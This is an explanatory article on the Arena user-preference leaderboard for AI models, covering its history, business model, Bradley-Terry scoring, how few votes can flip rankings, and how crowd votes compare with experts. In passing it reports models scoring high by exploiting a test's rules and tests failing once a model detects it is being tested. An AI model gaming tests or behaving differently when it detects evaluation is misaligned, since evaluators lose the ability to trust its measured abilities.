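# User-Preference Leaderboards as the Standard of AI Model Quality

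## How public voting became the measure of a model's quality

A user-preference leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by how much people like their output. Most of these leaderboards rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using votes from ordinary visitors to a website. The largest such site began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Before 2023, researchers judged language models mostly by fixed tests with known answers and by expert opinion. AI companies, investors and journalists now also cite a model's Arena ranking as evidence of its quality, and in October 2026 investors valued the company behind the site at $3.1 billion.

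### What happens in a battle

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on how the site works, includes a real example. A user pasted in a multiple-choice question from a biology course: what is the term for the way plants alternate between a form with one set of chromosomes and a form with two? Two unnamed models answered side by side. One gave only the correct option, "an alternation of generations". The other gave the same option, followed by two paragraphs on why it was right and the others were wrong. The short answer came from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and the long one from Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat, but users learn the names only after voting.

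Both models would get full marks if graded against an answer key. Chiang and colleagues include the case because a voter could reasonably prefer either answer. Someone checking homework may want only the correct option, while someone who has not understood the chapter may want the explanation.

Each such comparison is called a battle. The user can type any prompt and keep talking to both models until one seems better. Users who can't choose can vote for a tie or "both are bad". The founders asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because strangers don't share a grading standard, but each can say which of two answers is better. In the data up to January 2024, the average battle had 1.3 exchanges, with a prompt of about 95 tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers of about 269 tokens.

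Only blind votes count toward the public ranking. The founders filtered out conversations in which the name of a model or its maker came up, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from the site's other comparison mode, where users pick the models themselves, are also excluded. A statistical model then converts the blind votes into one score per model, on a scale that resembles chess ratings.

### Votes, thumbs and usage

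Votes are one of several preference signals, which measure what users like or choose. Many chat products also put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A click rates a single answer, and the user knows which product gave it and usually has no second answer to compare it with. Engagement metrics require no judgment from the user. The company counts how long people stay, how often they come back, or how much text they run through a model.

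OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between many companies' models, publishes a ranking by usage. In April 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed it as a possible top-tier evaluation. He argued that OpenRouter's customers have real tasks, their own private tests and a reason to choose well, in remarks that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, ranked first in OpenRouter's monthly table but 20th on Arena. Neither ranking measures quality alone. OpenRouter's customers pay by the token, so they consider price as well as quality, and the next two places in its table went to Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both small and cheap. Willison also pointed out that one very large customer could change the whole table by switching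 supplier.

In expert evaluation, people qualified in the subject check the answers against stated criteria. This is slow. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck a sample of battles, using a search engine to look up the facts, each battle took three to five minutes. In a fixed test, a program compares the model's output with an answer key at almost no cost, and anyone who repeats the test should get about the same result. In preference voting, by contrast, nobody checks whether an answer is true unless the user happens to.

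### Why fixed tests lost their standing

In early 2023, the standard evidence of a model's quality was its percentage score on a test such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These tests were cheap to run and repeatable, but they became less reliable as models grew, because developers train language models on most of the text they can find on the internet, including published test questions and their answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, gave this contamination as its first reason for building another evaluation. A model trained on the questions can repeat the answers without being able to solve new problems of the same type, and the score alone does not show whether it can solve them.

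Scores also approached the maximum. If every leading model gets more than nine questions in ten right, the remaining gaps are so small that luck or a few errors in the answer key can decide the order. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) describes how, as models became more alike, further gains on the tests meant less and less to buyers, who still had to work out which model to put in front of customers. Also, much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a letter or a travel plan, has no single right answer to put in a key.

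These problems persist. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reported in October that AI companies had found their own models scoring high by exploiting a test's rules, without necessarily having the ability the test was meant to measure. In its funding announcement that month, Arena added the newer complaint that a fixed test stops working once a model detects that it is being tested.

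Live voting looked like a remedy for most of these problems. Users bring new questions every day, so there is no fixed list to leak. Zhang's *LMArena*, a company profile from the investor-run site Contrary Research, reports that about 75% of each day's prompts were new in December 2024. Voting also has no maximum score, since people can still prefer one of two excellent answers, and voters can judge a letter or a travel plan without an answer key. The founders' 2024 conference slides, *Chatbot Arena* by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, go further and call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

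That is a much bigger claim than the one about leaks. Contamination can be addressed with new questions that still have answer keys. Chiang and colleagues themselves cite the weekly programming contests on Codeforces, where the problems are new and the solutions are still right or wrong. A test can also keep its questions fixed and score by preference, as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval did, using another AI model in place of the human judge. Arena changed both the questions and the scoring. New prompts address the leaks, but scoring by preference needs a separate justification, namely that what users prefer is what a model should be good at. This is plausible for letters and travel plans, but for the biology question it holds only if the voter can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

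### From student project to company

LMSYS published its first ranking on May 3, 2023, after about a week of voting, in the blog post *Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023). LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, took first place. The organizers were therefore ranking their own model from the start, although they were not selling anything at that point.

By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. It moved to its own web address that September, partly to give it more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In April 2025 the site passed three million votes and 400 public models, according to Arena, which had also run more than 300 pre-release tests.

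The same month, the founders turned the project into a company, then called LMArena. They admitted that they had not fully worked out a business model, but said their likely customers were AI companies that wanted neutral evaluations to speed up development. In May 2025, before the company had a product, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led a first funding round of $100 million.

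The company launched the product, called AI Evaluations, on September 16, 2025. Customers pay to have Arena's users compare models, including models the customers have not released, and receive the results with a detailed analysis. They also get samples of the underlying feedback so they can check the figures (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By January 2026 the service had annualized revenue of about $30 million, and a new $150 million funding round valued the company at $1.7 billion, which Reuters noted was triple its valuation about eight months earlier. Later that month, the company dropped the "LM" from its name and reported more than five million monthly users in 150 countries.

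Revenue then more than tripled in half a year. In June 2026 the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualized revenue, recent sales projected over twelve months, had reached $100 million. He put the site's totals at 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over ten million visitors a month. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the income depends on consumption and, unlike a subscription, does not recur by contract. The research firm Sacra explains that customers pay by the volume of battles, votes and prompts they use, and infers from the speed of growth that early sales came from a small number of very large buyers. If that is right, revenue could fall quickly when even a few AI laboratories test less.

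Investors still backed Arena. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October 2026 round at a $3.1 billion valuation. By then Arena was also scoring AI agents on long tasks, and it released a first index of how far models depart from human values in use.

### What laboratories, investors and the press do with the ranks

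AI laboratories use Arena both before and after a launch. According to Zhang, they enter unreleased variants under anonymous labels before a launch and use the votes to choose among sometimes dozens of internal candidates. For example, Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ran on the site as "Nano-Banana", and Arena told users in August 2025 which model had been behind the name. A high rank is also publicity at launch. Meta promoted Llama 4 in April 2025 with the score of a variant. According to Arena's statement in Willison (2025), Meta had customized that variant for human preference, and it differed from the model Meta released.

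Investors can use the rankings to quickly compare companies whose products are hard to tell apart from outside. Willison wrote in 2025 that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. The TechCrunch podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* describes the leaderboard as influencing funding, launches and publicity. Reporters also treat the rankings as news. IT之家 ended its story on the October funding round with Arena's latest rankings, which had several OpenAI models near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

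Arena also uses the votes in a product called Max. According to Sacra, Max has learned from millions of votes to pick which company's model should answer a user's prompt. A model that wins battles can therefore gain traffic as well as prestige.

Much of the testimony about Arena's importance comes from its investors. A Lightspeed partner called its data "an indispensable ingredient" in how leading laboratories improve their products, and another investor called its method "a de facto standard", but both statements appear in LMArena's own funding announcement from May 2025. The laboratories' behavior is better evidence. They pay large amounts for the service, and Meta prepared a special model for the voters, which would make little sense if nobody important read the ranking.

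The Meta case is also an example of Goodhart's law (after the British economist Charles Goodhart), which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. Buyers can learn something from a test score as long as developers are trying to build a good model and the score follows from that. When the score itself brings in funding and customers, developers have reason to raise it by any means, including ones that don't improve the model. This happened to the fixed tests, and Arena's success gave developers the same reason to aim at votes.

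### Referee and supplier

Arena sells a service to AI companies that it publicly ranks. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among its primary customers. Arena received money from ranked companies even before it offered the paid service. In their paper's acknowledgments, Chiang and colleagues thank Google and Microsoft for support, along with a16z, which later became a lead investor in Arena.

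When LMArena incorporated, it promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider" and argued that the business could not succeed without the community's trust. Sacra similarly argues that a private evaluation from Arena would be worth little to laboratories if they came to think that rank was for sale.

When critics alleged favoritism in pre-release testing, Arena replied that any provider may submit as many public and private variants as it likes, as long as the site has capacity. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 30, 2026, adds that once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it and Arena will publish the score. The company has published its ranking code and releases part of its data, and since July 2025 it has kept a public log of changes to its method.

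These constraints are real, and the most important is the rule against halting a test, which stops a paying customer from hiding a bad result for a model already on the market. Publishing the code allows less outside scrutiny than it may seem to. Arena writes that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the released data, but on the same page it describes that data as a fraction of the whole, so an outsider can check the method but cannot recompute the full ranking.

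The argument from self-interest also has a gap. Arena has a strong reason not to favor one customer over another, since the loser would notice and complain. It has much less reason to resist rules that suit all the large customers, such as generous private testing, at the expense of small developers and the public. The Next Web likens Arena's role to that of auditors and rating agencies in financial markets. The comparison is apt and should worry Arena's readers, because bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, and in the years before 2008 those agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed, even though their own reputations were at stake.

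### Rival arenas

Buyers who distrust Arena have alternatives, though few are free of similar ties. Scale AI, which supplies labeled data for training, runs SEAL Showdown, which aims to better represent particular languages, regions and professions in its rankings. Meta, whose models any such ranking has to include, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Design Arena, which has about ten employees, collects votes on visual and creative work. According to Sacra, its most profitable lines are evaluation contracts and licenses to its preference data, so it too earns money from the votes it gathers. The French government's compar:IA collects preferences on French-language answers. Artificial Analysis bases its main comparisons on its own tests of capability, price and speed instead of public votes.

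The business is hard to enter. Yupp, founded in 2024, planned, much like Arena, to let the public use many models for free and sell what their choices revealed to AI laboratories. It drew more than 1.3 million users and signed up some paying laboratories. On March 31, 2026, it announced that it was closing because it had not found strong enough demand, as IT之家 reported in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). Arena probably did better partly because it had given its ranking away for more than two years before it charged anyone, and by then the laboratories were already citing it.

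## Turning votes into a ranking

Arena starts from a table with one row per battle, listing the two AI models and the user's vote. Counting wins would favor models that faced weak opponents. It would also leave most pairs of models uncompared. The text ranking of November 2026 has 427 models, or 90,951 possible pairs, many of which have never been matched because Arena retires old models. Arena therefore needs a method that compares two models through the opponents they have faced.

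### From votes to strengths

Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system. Elo adjusts both players' ratings after every game, and according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), the ranking can depend on how large an adjustment the organizers choose. Elo also gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players, whose skill changes, but AI models normally don't change after release. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) also argued for dropping Elo because scores updated after each vote never converge to the models' true strengths, while scores fitted to all the votes at once do, provided that true strengths exist.

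Arena now makes that fit with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model a single number θ, its strength, and derives the probability of a win from the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

Equal strengths give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so Arena estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with +1 in the first model's column, −1 in the second model's column and 0 everywhere else. The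 outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The fitted coefficients are the estimated strengths. Adding the same amount to every strength would not change the predictions, so the fit holds one model's strength at zero.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats C in 60 of 100, but A and C have never met. The best-fitting difference between the scores in each tested pair is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. To compare A with C, the formula multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, and predicts that A would win 69% of the time. Arena ranks models that have never faced each other this way. The prediction could be wrong, and checking it would require battles between A and C.

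Arena corrects its ranking in two ways. First, because it shows new and leading models more often than others, it reweights the votes to treat models with fewer battles fairly, according to LMArena. Second, it adds columns to the regression to account for biases. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these voters favored both the answer on the left and answers from models made by the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena gave each bias its own column so that the advantage would not count toward a model's strength. Style control uses the same method for length and formatting.

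### The Arena scale

The strengths come out as small decimals. Arena stretches them to the chess scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and adds a constant. For a gap of D points:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of battles, and a lead of 200 points means winning 76%. The constant added to every score is arbitrary, so a score of 1500 has meaning only in comparison with another score. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, Arena had fixed an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and placed all the others relative to it.

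IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's tables, reported that Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking in early September 2026 with 1507 points and that every model in the top ten had at least 1492. For a 15-point gap, the higher-ranked model's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−15/400)), or 0.522. The leader would therefore win about 52 of 100 battles against a model at 1492, counting ties as half a win, a difference few users would notice in a day's work.

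The latest table is a little more spread out. On November 22, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 text votes, with Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1527 and Claude Opus 4.7 tenth at 1501. That 26-point gap means the leader wins about 54% of battles against the tenth model. Claude Fable 5 had fallen from first place to sixth as five newer models came in above it, though its score had dropped only three points, to 1504. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another, and a two-point lead corresponds to 503 expected wins in 1,000 battles.

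### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula covers only wins and losses. Arena therefore counts each decisive vote twice and each tie as one win for each model, which makes a tie worth half a win to each. If A wins 50 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 20, the regression treats the record as 60 to 40, a lead of 70 points. Without the ties, the record is 50 to 30 and the lead is 89 points.

Ties therefore pull the scores together, and they are common. Arena also publishes a version of the ranking that excludes them. In mid-November, the leader had 1550 points from 3,309 votes in that version and 1526 points from 4,273 votes in the main one, so nearly a quarter of its battles had ended in a tie. The top eight places were the same in both versions, but an Anthropic model that was eleventh in the main ranking was ninth in the one without ties.

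*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) criticized Elo-type rankings for failing to account for ties. Ion Stoica, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the founders' paper on Arena. Counting a tie as half a win for each model keeps the vote but loses information, because two models that always tie get the same scores as two models that each win half of their battles. A buyer could treat the first pair as interchangeable, but in the second pair each model may be clearly better for certain tasks.

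### From scores to ranks

Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score, a range meant to allow for luck in the votes. It used to compute these intervals with the bootstrap, which refits the ranking many times on random resamples of the votes, but now uses a much faster direct formula. An interval's width depends mainly on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one Arena point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate. Over 4,273 battles, luck can easily add or remove about 60 wins, which shifts the score by about 10 points.

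Until November 2025, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. Arena then replaced this with two figures. The raw rank sorts the models by score and allows no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals permit, and Arena defines its two ends like this:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end
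- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

These rows come from Arena's text ranking for November 9–15, 2026, with the names as IT之家 reported them.

| Model | Score | Interval | Votes | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ±10 | 1516–1536 | 4,273 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ±5 | 1517–1527 | 20,779 | 2 | 1–3 |
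| Muse Wonder | 1511 ±6 | 1505–1517 | 12,696 | 3 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±6 | 1501–1513 | 15,793 | 4 | 3–10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1485 ±10 | 1475–1495 | 3,995 | 24 | 9–50 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. Its best rank is 1 because no other model's interval starts above 1536, and its worst is 3 because two models, Argon and Muse Wonder, have intervals that reach above 1516. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with under 4,000 votes, could rank anywhere from 9th to 50th. Further down the table, a model with 819 votes has an interval of ±21 and could rank anywhere from 225th to 295th.

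The spread is more informative than the old shared ranks, which showed only the best rank in it. However, the raw rank now gives every model its own place, even when the votes can't separate it from its neighbors, and a raw rank of 1 is much easier to put in a press release than a spread of 1–3. Arena also defines ties oddly, calling two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. Gemini 4 Carbon (1–3) and Claude Opus 5.5 (3–10) both include third place, so they count as tied even though their intervals don't touch.

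A difference can also be well established and still small. The tenth model in that table scored 1497 ± 5, clearly below the interval of the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. These voters almost certainly preferred Gemini 4 Carbon, but a 29-point lead means it would win only 54% of battles between the two.

### What one score per model assumes

The intervals allow for luck in the votes, but they are calculated on the assumption that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. First, it assumes that each AI model has a fixed strength, but companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, and voters' questions change too. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four of its other rankings, including coding and search, using only votes cast on or after July 1. Its changelog gave no reason, but discarding older votes would make sense if the model had changed since they were cast.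 The May 2026 change brought in longer and harder prompts and more coding, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added past votes of this kind, so a score can move even when the model stays the same.

A single scale also can't represent cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, no set of strengths can reproduce the results. The regression gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pairing. Voters can produce a cycle even when each one's preferences are consistent. Suppose one voter ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

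The third assumption is that one can average voters' preferences. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 70% of the time and novelists prefer A 30% of the time. If both groups cast the same number of votes, A and B get equal scores, which describes neither group. If more programmers then join the site and vote, A moves ahead although neither model has changed.

### How a third model can reverse the other two

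When voters disagree, the Bradley-Terry model implicitly combines their votes using the Borda count, a rule well known to voting theorists. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this, as *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to the second and one to the third, and the candidate with the most points wins. Ranking candidates by total points is the same as ranking them by how often voters prefer them to an opponent, averaged over voters and opponents.

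At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, since otherwise a small change in its strength would fit the votes better. When every pair of models meets equally often, stronger models have more predicted wins, so the model with the most wins gets the highest score. If every voter judges every pair, ranking the models by score, total wins or Borda points produces the same order.

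Suppose there are five voters and only two models. Three voters prefer A and two prefer B, so A leads with 60% of the votes, or 70 Arena points. Now a third model, C, joins. The first three voters rank the models A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If each voter judges each pair once, the wins are:

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Borda points |
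|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 7 |

Adding C, the weakest of the three, moves B from second place to first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these 15 votes puts B about 53 points above A and predicts that A would beat B 42% of the time, although A won 60% of their battles.

The new order may be reasonable. Two of the five voters like A least of all, which the contest between A and B alone couldn't reveal, and B is nobody's last choice. Someone choosing one model for a whole office might well want B. But the order depends on which other models are in the ranking, and AI companies decide which models to submit. Arena argues in its policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often it samples each model. Reweighting can correct for how often C appears, but in this example C already met A and B equally often,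 and the order still reversed. Fleisig and colleagues also tested how a company could exploit this effect, a tactic best discussed with the other forms of strategic voting.

### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes would have to be removed before the top model changed. Testing every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two closely ranked models, and deleted the votes with the largest effect. They then refitted the whole ranking to confirm that the order had changed. For about 50,000 votes, the whole procedure takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

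The researchers used 57,477 public Arena votes from the period when versions of GPT-4 led the ranking. Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, replaced GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview in first place. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five. In the two votes that decided first place, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a vote influences the fit more when its result is further from the predicted one. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 review the two votes, it judged both atypical of what users prefer.

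Deleting votes at random had less effect. The researchers removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the same model stayed first in 77 of the trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials.

Huang and colleagues ran the same check on MT-Bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert judges. Its ranking was much more stable, and changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. They suggest that the expert judges and careful questions may explain this. The judges are probably not the main reason, because the ranking was also fairly stable with an AI model as the judge, where changing the leader required removing 40 of 2,400 votes. MT-Bench also compares only six models, and they found that rankings are easiest to reverse where scores are close. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top basketball team, so a fragile first place isn't unique to AI rankings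 or anonymous voters.

Arena's intervals already warn readers about close scores, so Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the older interval-based ranks, which allowed models to share first place. Removing 29 votes, still only 0.05% of the total, changed the group in first place. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the change was that another model joined the group, and any cutoff will leave some model just outside it. But the researchers are right that intervals and worst-case deletion measure different risks. The intervals assume that votes are independent draws from one population, whereas on a voting site the same person may cast many votes, and people with similar tastes may arrive together.

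In May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extended the test in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They reversed and added votes as well as deleting them, choosing each change by its estimated effect. The top model in the same set of 57,477 votes changed after five deletions, three reversals or nine additions. Nine additions were enough even when every added vote went to the model with the higher score. Someone could therefore change a close first place just by choosing which pairs voters see, without any false votes.

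They count five deletions, while Huang and colleagues found two. For Arena's web development ranking, the counts are further apart, at 179 and 18. Both teams use approximations to search for influential votes, so a smaller set may always exist, and differences in how they handle ties may also affect the counts. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the general finding that a very small share of the votes can be enough.

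Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which the lower model's whole interval had to move above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes on average across their data sets. For 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, for example, the number of deletions needed rose from 2 to 19.

They also measured the order of the whole list with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. After they reversed 30 carefully chosen votes, tau was still about 0.985. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, so only about 15 pairs had changed order. The list as a whole therefore seems robust, at least to small disturbances, although the researchers count this result as evidence that the ranking is not robust. Thirty votes are too few to show what several thousand would do. Removing a model had a much larger effect, as one would expect from the Borda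 example. When they took out one well-connected model and all its votes, 28 others changed rank.

The same arithmetic applies to the current leaders. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was four points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. By a rough calculation, turning about 25 of Carbon's 4,273 votes from wins into losses would have erased that lead. Luck alone could account for more than twice as many, so the votes could not reliably show which of the two was better. Large gaps are much more reliable. On November 22, IBM's small model Granite 4.1 8B had 1305 points, 222 fewer than the leader, so it would lose about 78% of their battles. More than a quarter of their battles would have to go the other way to bring the two level.

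## Who votes, and how crowd verdicts compare with experts

Arena's scores measure its voters' preferences on the questions they choose to ask. Anyone can use the site, so outsiders know about its voters mainly from their internet addresses, languages and prompts.

### The voters

Chiang and colleagues (2024) guessed, without survey data, that most users would be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. Zhang lists researchers, students, software developers and machine-learning engineers, but doesn't say how many there are of each.

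The best evidence on individual voters is LMSYS's published log of 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 491,867 voter identifiers in it, an average of fewer than four votes each. An identifier is a scrambled internet address, so a whole office may share one, and one person may have several. In battles between models whose versions never changed, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes.

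Voters also became harder to please. Chen and colleagues studied fourteen pairs of unchanged models that voters had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, which also appeared among easy English prompts alone. Votes from the same identifier grew harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Both groups had probably got used to better AI. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. That is reassuring for Arena, which ranks models by comparison, but a company that tracks how many users are satisfied with an unchanged product could mistake rising expectations for a decline in quality.

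### The prompts

In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. By mid-2025 the English share had fallen to slightly more than half, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. LMArena classed 37% of the prompts as hard, 26% as coding, 12% as creative writing and 7% as mathematics, with some prompts in more than one category. These shares are approximate because an AI model assigns the labels. When LMArena switched to a stricter model, the share labelled as instruction following dropped sharply. By Zhang's figure, 75% of each day's prompts were new.

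Chiang and colleagues sorted the early prompts by topic into 600 groups, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only 1% of the total. They then took 30 prompts from each of several groups and had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70B-chat. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on movie recommendations. Those win rates correspond to gaps of nearly 600 points and about 20 points on the Arena scale. Thirty prompts per group are too few for precise figures, but a site whose visitors mostly wanted movie recommendations would have ranked the two models almost level.

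The mix of prompts also affects what developers have reason to improve. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied this in a simulation at Google DeepMind. They described each prompt by how much it depends on each of several skills, and each AI model by how good it is at those skills. A model's average advantage over the others is then:

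average advantage = p̄ · (m − m̄)

Here p̄ is the average prompt, m is the model's list of skills, and m̄ is the average model's list. The dot means multiplying the two lists skill by skill and adding the results. If the average prompt is 70% coding and 30% writing, one unit of improvement in coding raises the model's advantage by 0.7, while the same improvement in writing raises it by 0.3. A developer who wants a higher rank should therefore work on coding.

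Liu and colleagues then added one new model at a time, each designed to take first place. Over 32 runs, the models became more and more specialized in whichever skills the first prompts had overrepresented. The effect was stronger when the researchers also kept adding the prompts that best separated the models, which is a common way to choose test questions.

Their remedy treats evaluation as a game. One player chooses prompts and earns points when they separate the models, while two others choose models and try to beat each other. The ratings come from an equilibrium of this game, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The researchers designed the equilibrium so that copies of a prompt together count as one. In the simulation, this method kept both models and prompts diverse.

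Whether that is an improvement depends on why a type of prompt is common. If one enthusiast submits the same riddle a thousand times, the copies should not count. But if a quarter of users need help with code, a ranking for the average user should give coding about that much weight. The simulation also assumes that developers care only about rank, so it shows which way Arena pushes them, but not how far they go.

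### Crowd and experts on the same battles

A voter only has to type a prompt and click. Reading both answers properly would take more than a minute and a half at the average answer length in the early data, and checking the facts would take longer.

To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck and fact-check 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two of these experts judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share of battles in which two judges agreed.

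| Judges compared | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voter and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voter and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

The founders concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most disagreements between experts to questions with no single right answer, and most of the remaining gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They put that gap at 5 to 10 percentage points, which is a fair average, but the two columns differ widely. In the comparisons against Llama-2-13B, the experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 points more often than with the voters. In those against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert.

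Agreement of 73% or 78% is also less impressive than it sounds, because voters and experts both usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo. Voters chose it over Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles, and experts did in 87% to 89%. Ignoring ties, two judges who chose it that often but picked those battles at random would agree about 74% of the time. Counting ties as a separate result would lower that baseline, so the voters may have done clearly better than chance. But the test is weak evidence that a typical voter could identify the better answer in a particular battle.

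The test is better evidence about the totals. Voters and experts chose the same overall winner in both match-ups, but voters gave it a smaller lead. For Llama-2-13B, the voters' win rate corresponds to a gap of about 250 Arena points and the experts' to 330 or 370. Careless votes would have this effect, since random mistakes pull every result toward 50%. Both contests were lopsided, so the test can't show whether voters and experts would rank today's leaders, which are often only a few points apart, in the same order.

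A later study, with closer contests and a task that people can judge by eye, found higher agreement. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) describes BioMotion Arena, where visitors compare AI-generated animations, such as a walking figure made of dots. Two experts rejudged 150 battles between OpenAI's o3 and two other models. They agreed with the public in 84% to 89% of battles and with each other in about 95%. Against one of the opponents, Qwen3-32B, o3 won 62% of the battles according to the public and 63% and 65% according to the experts. Random voting at those win rates would have produced agreement of only a little over 50%.

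Surge AI judged Arena's own votes much more harshly, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 its staff reviewed. In one battle, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, and the losing answer had correctly said that their volumes differ. In another battle, the winning answer gave the wrong scene for one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge attributes such votes to people who skim for two seconds and choose whatever looks impressive.

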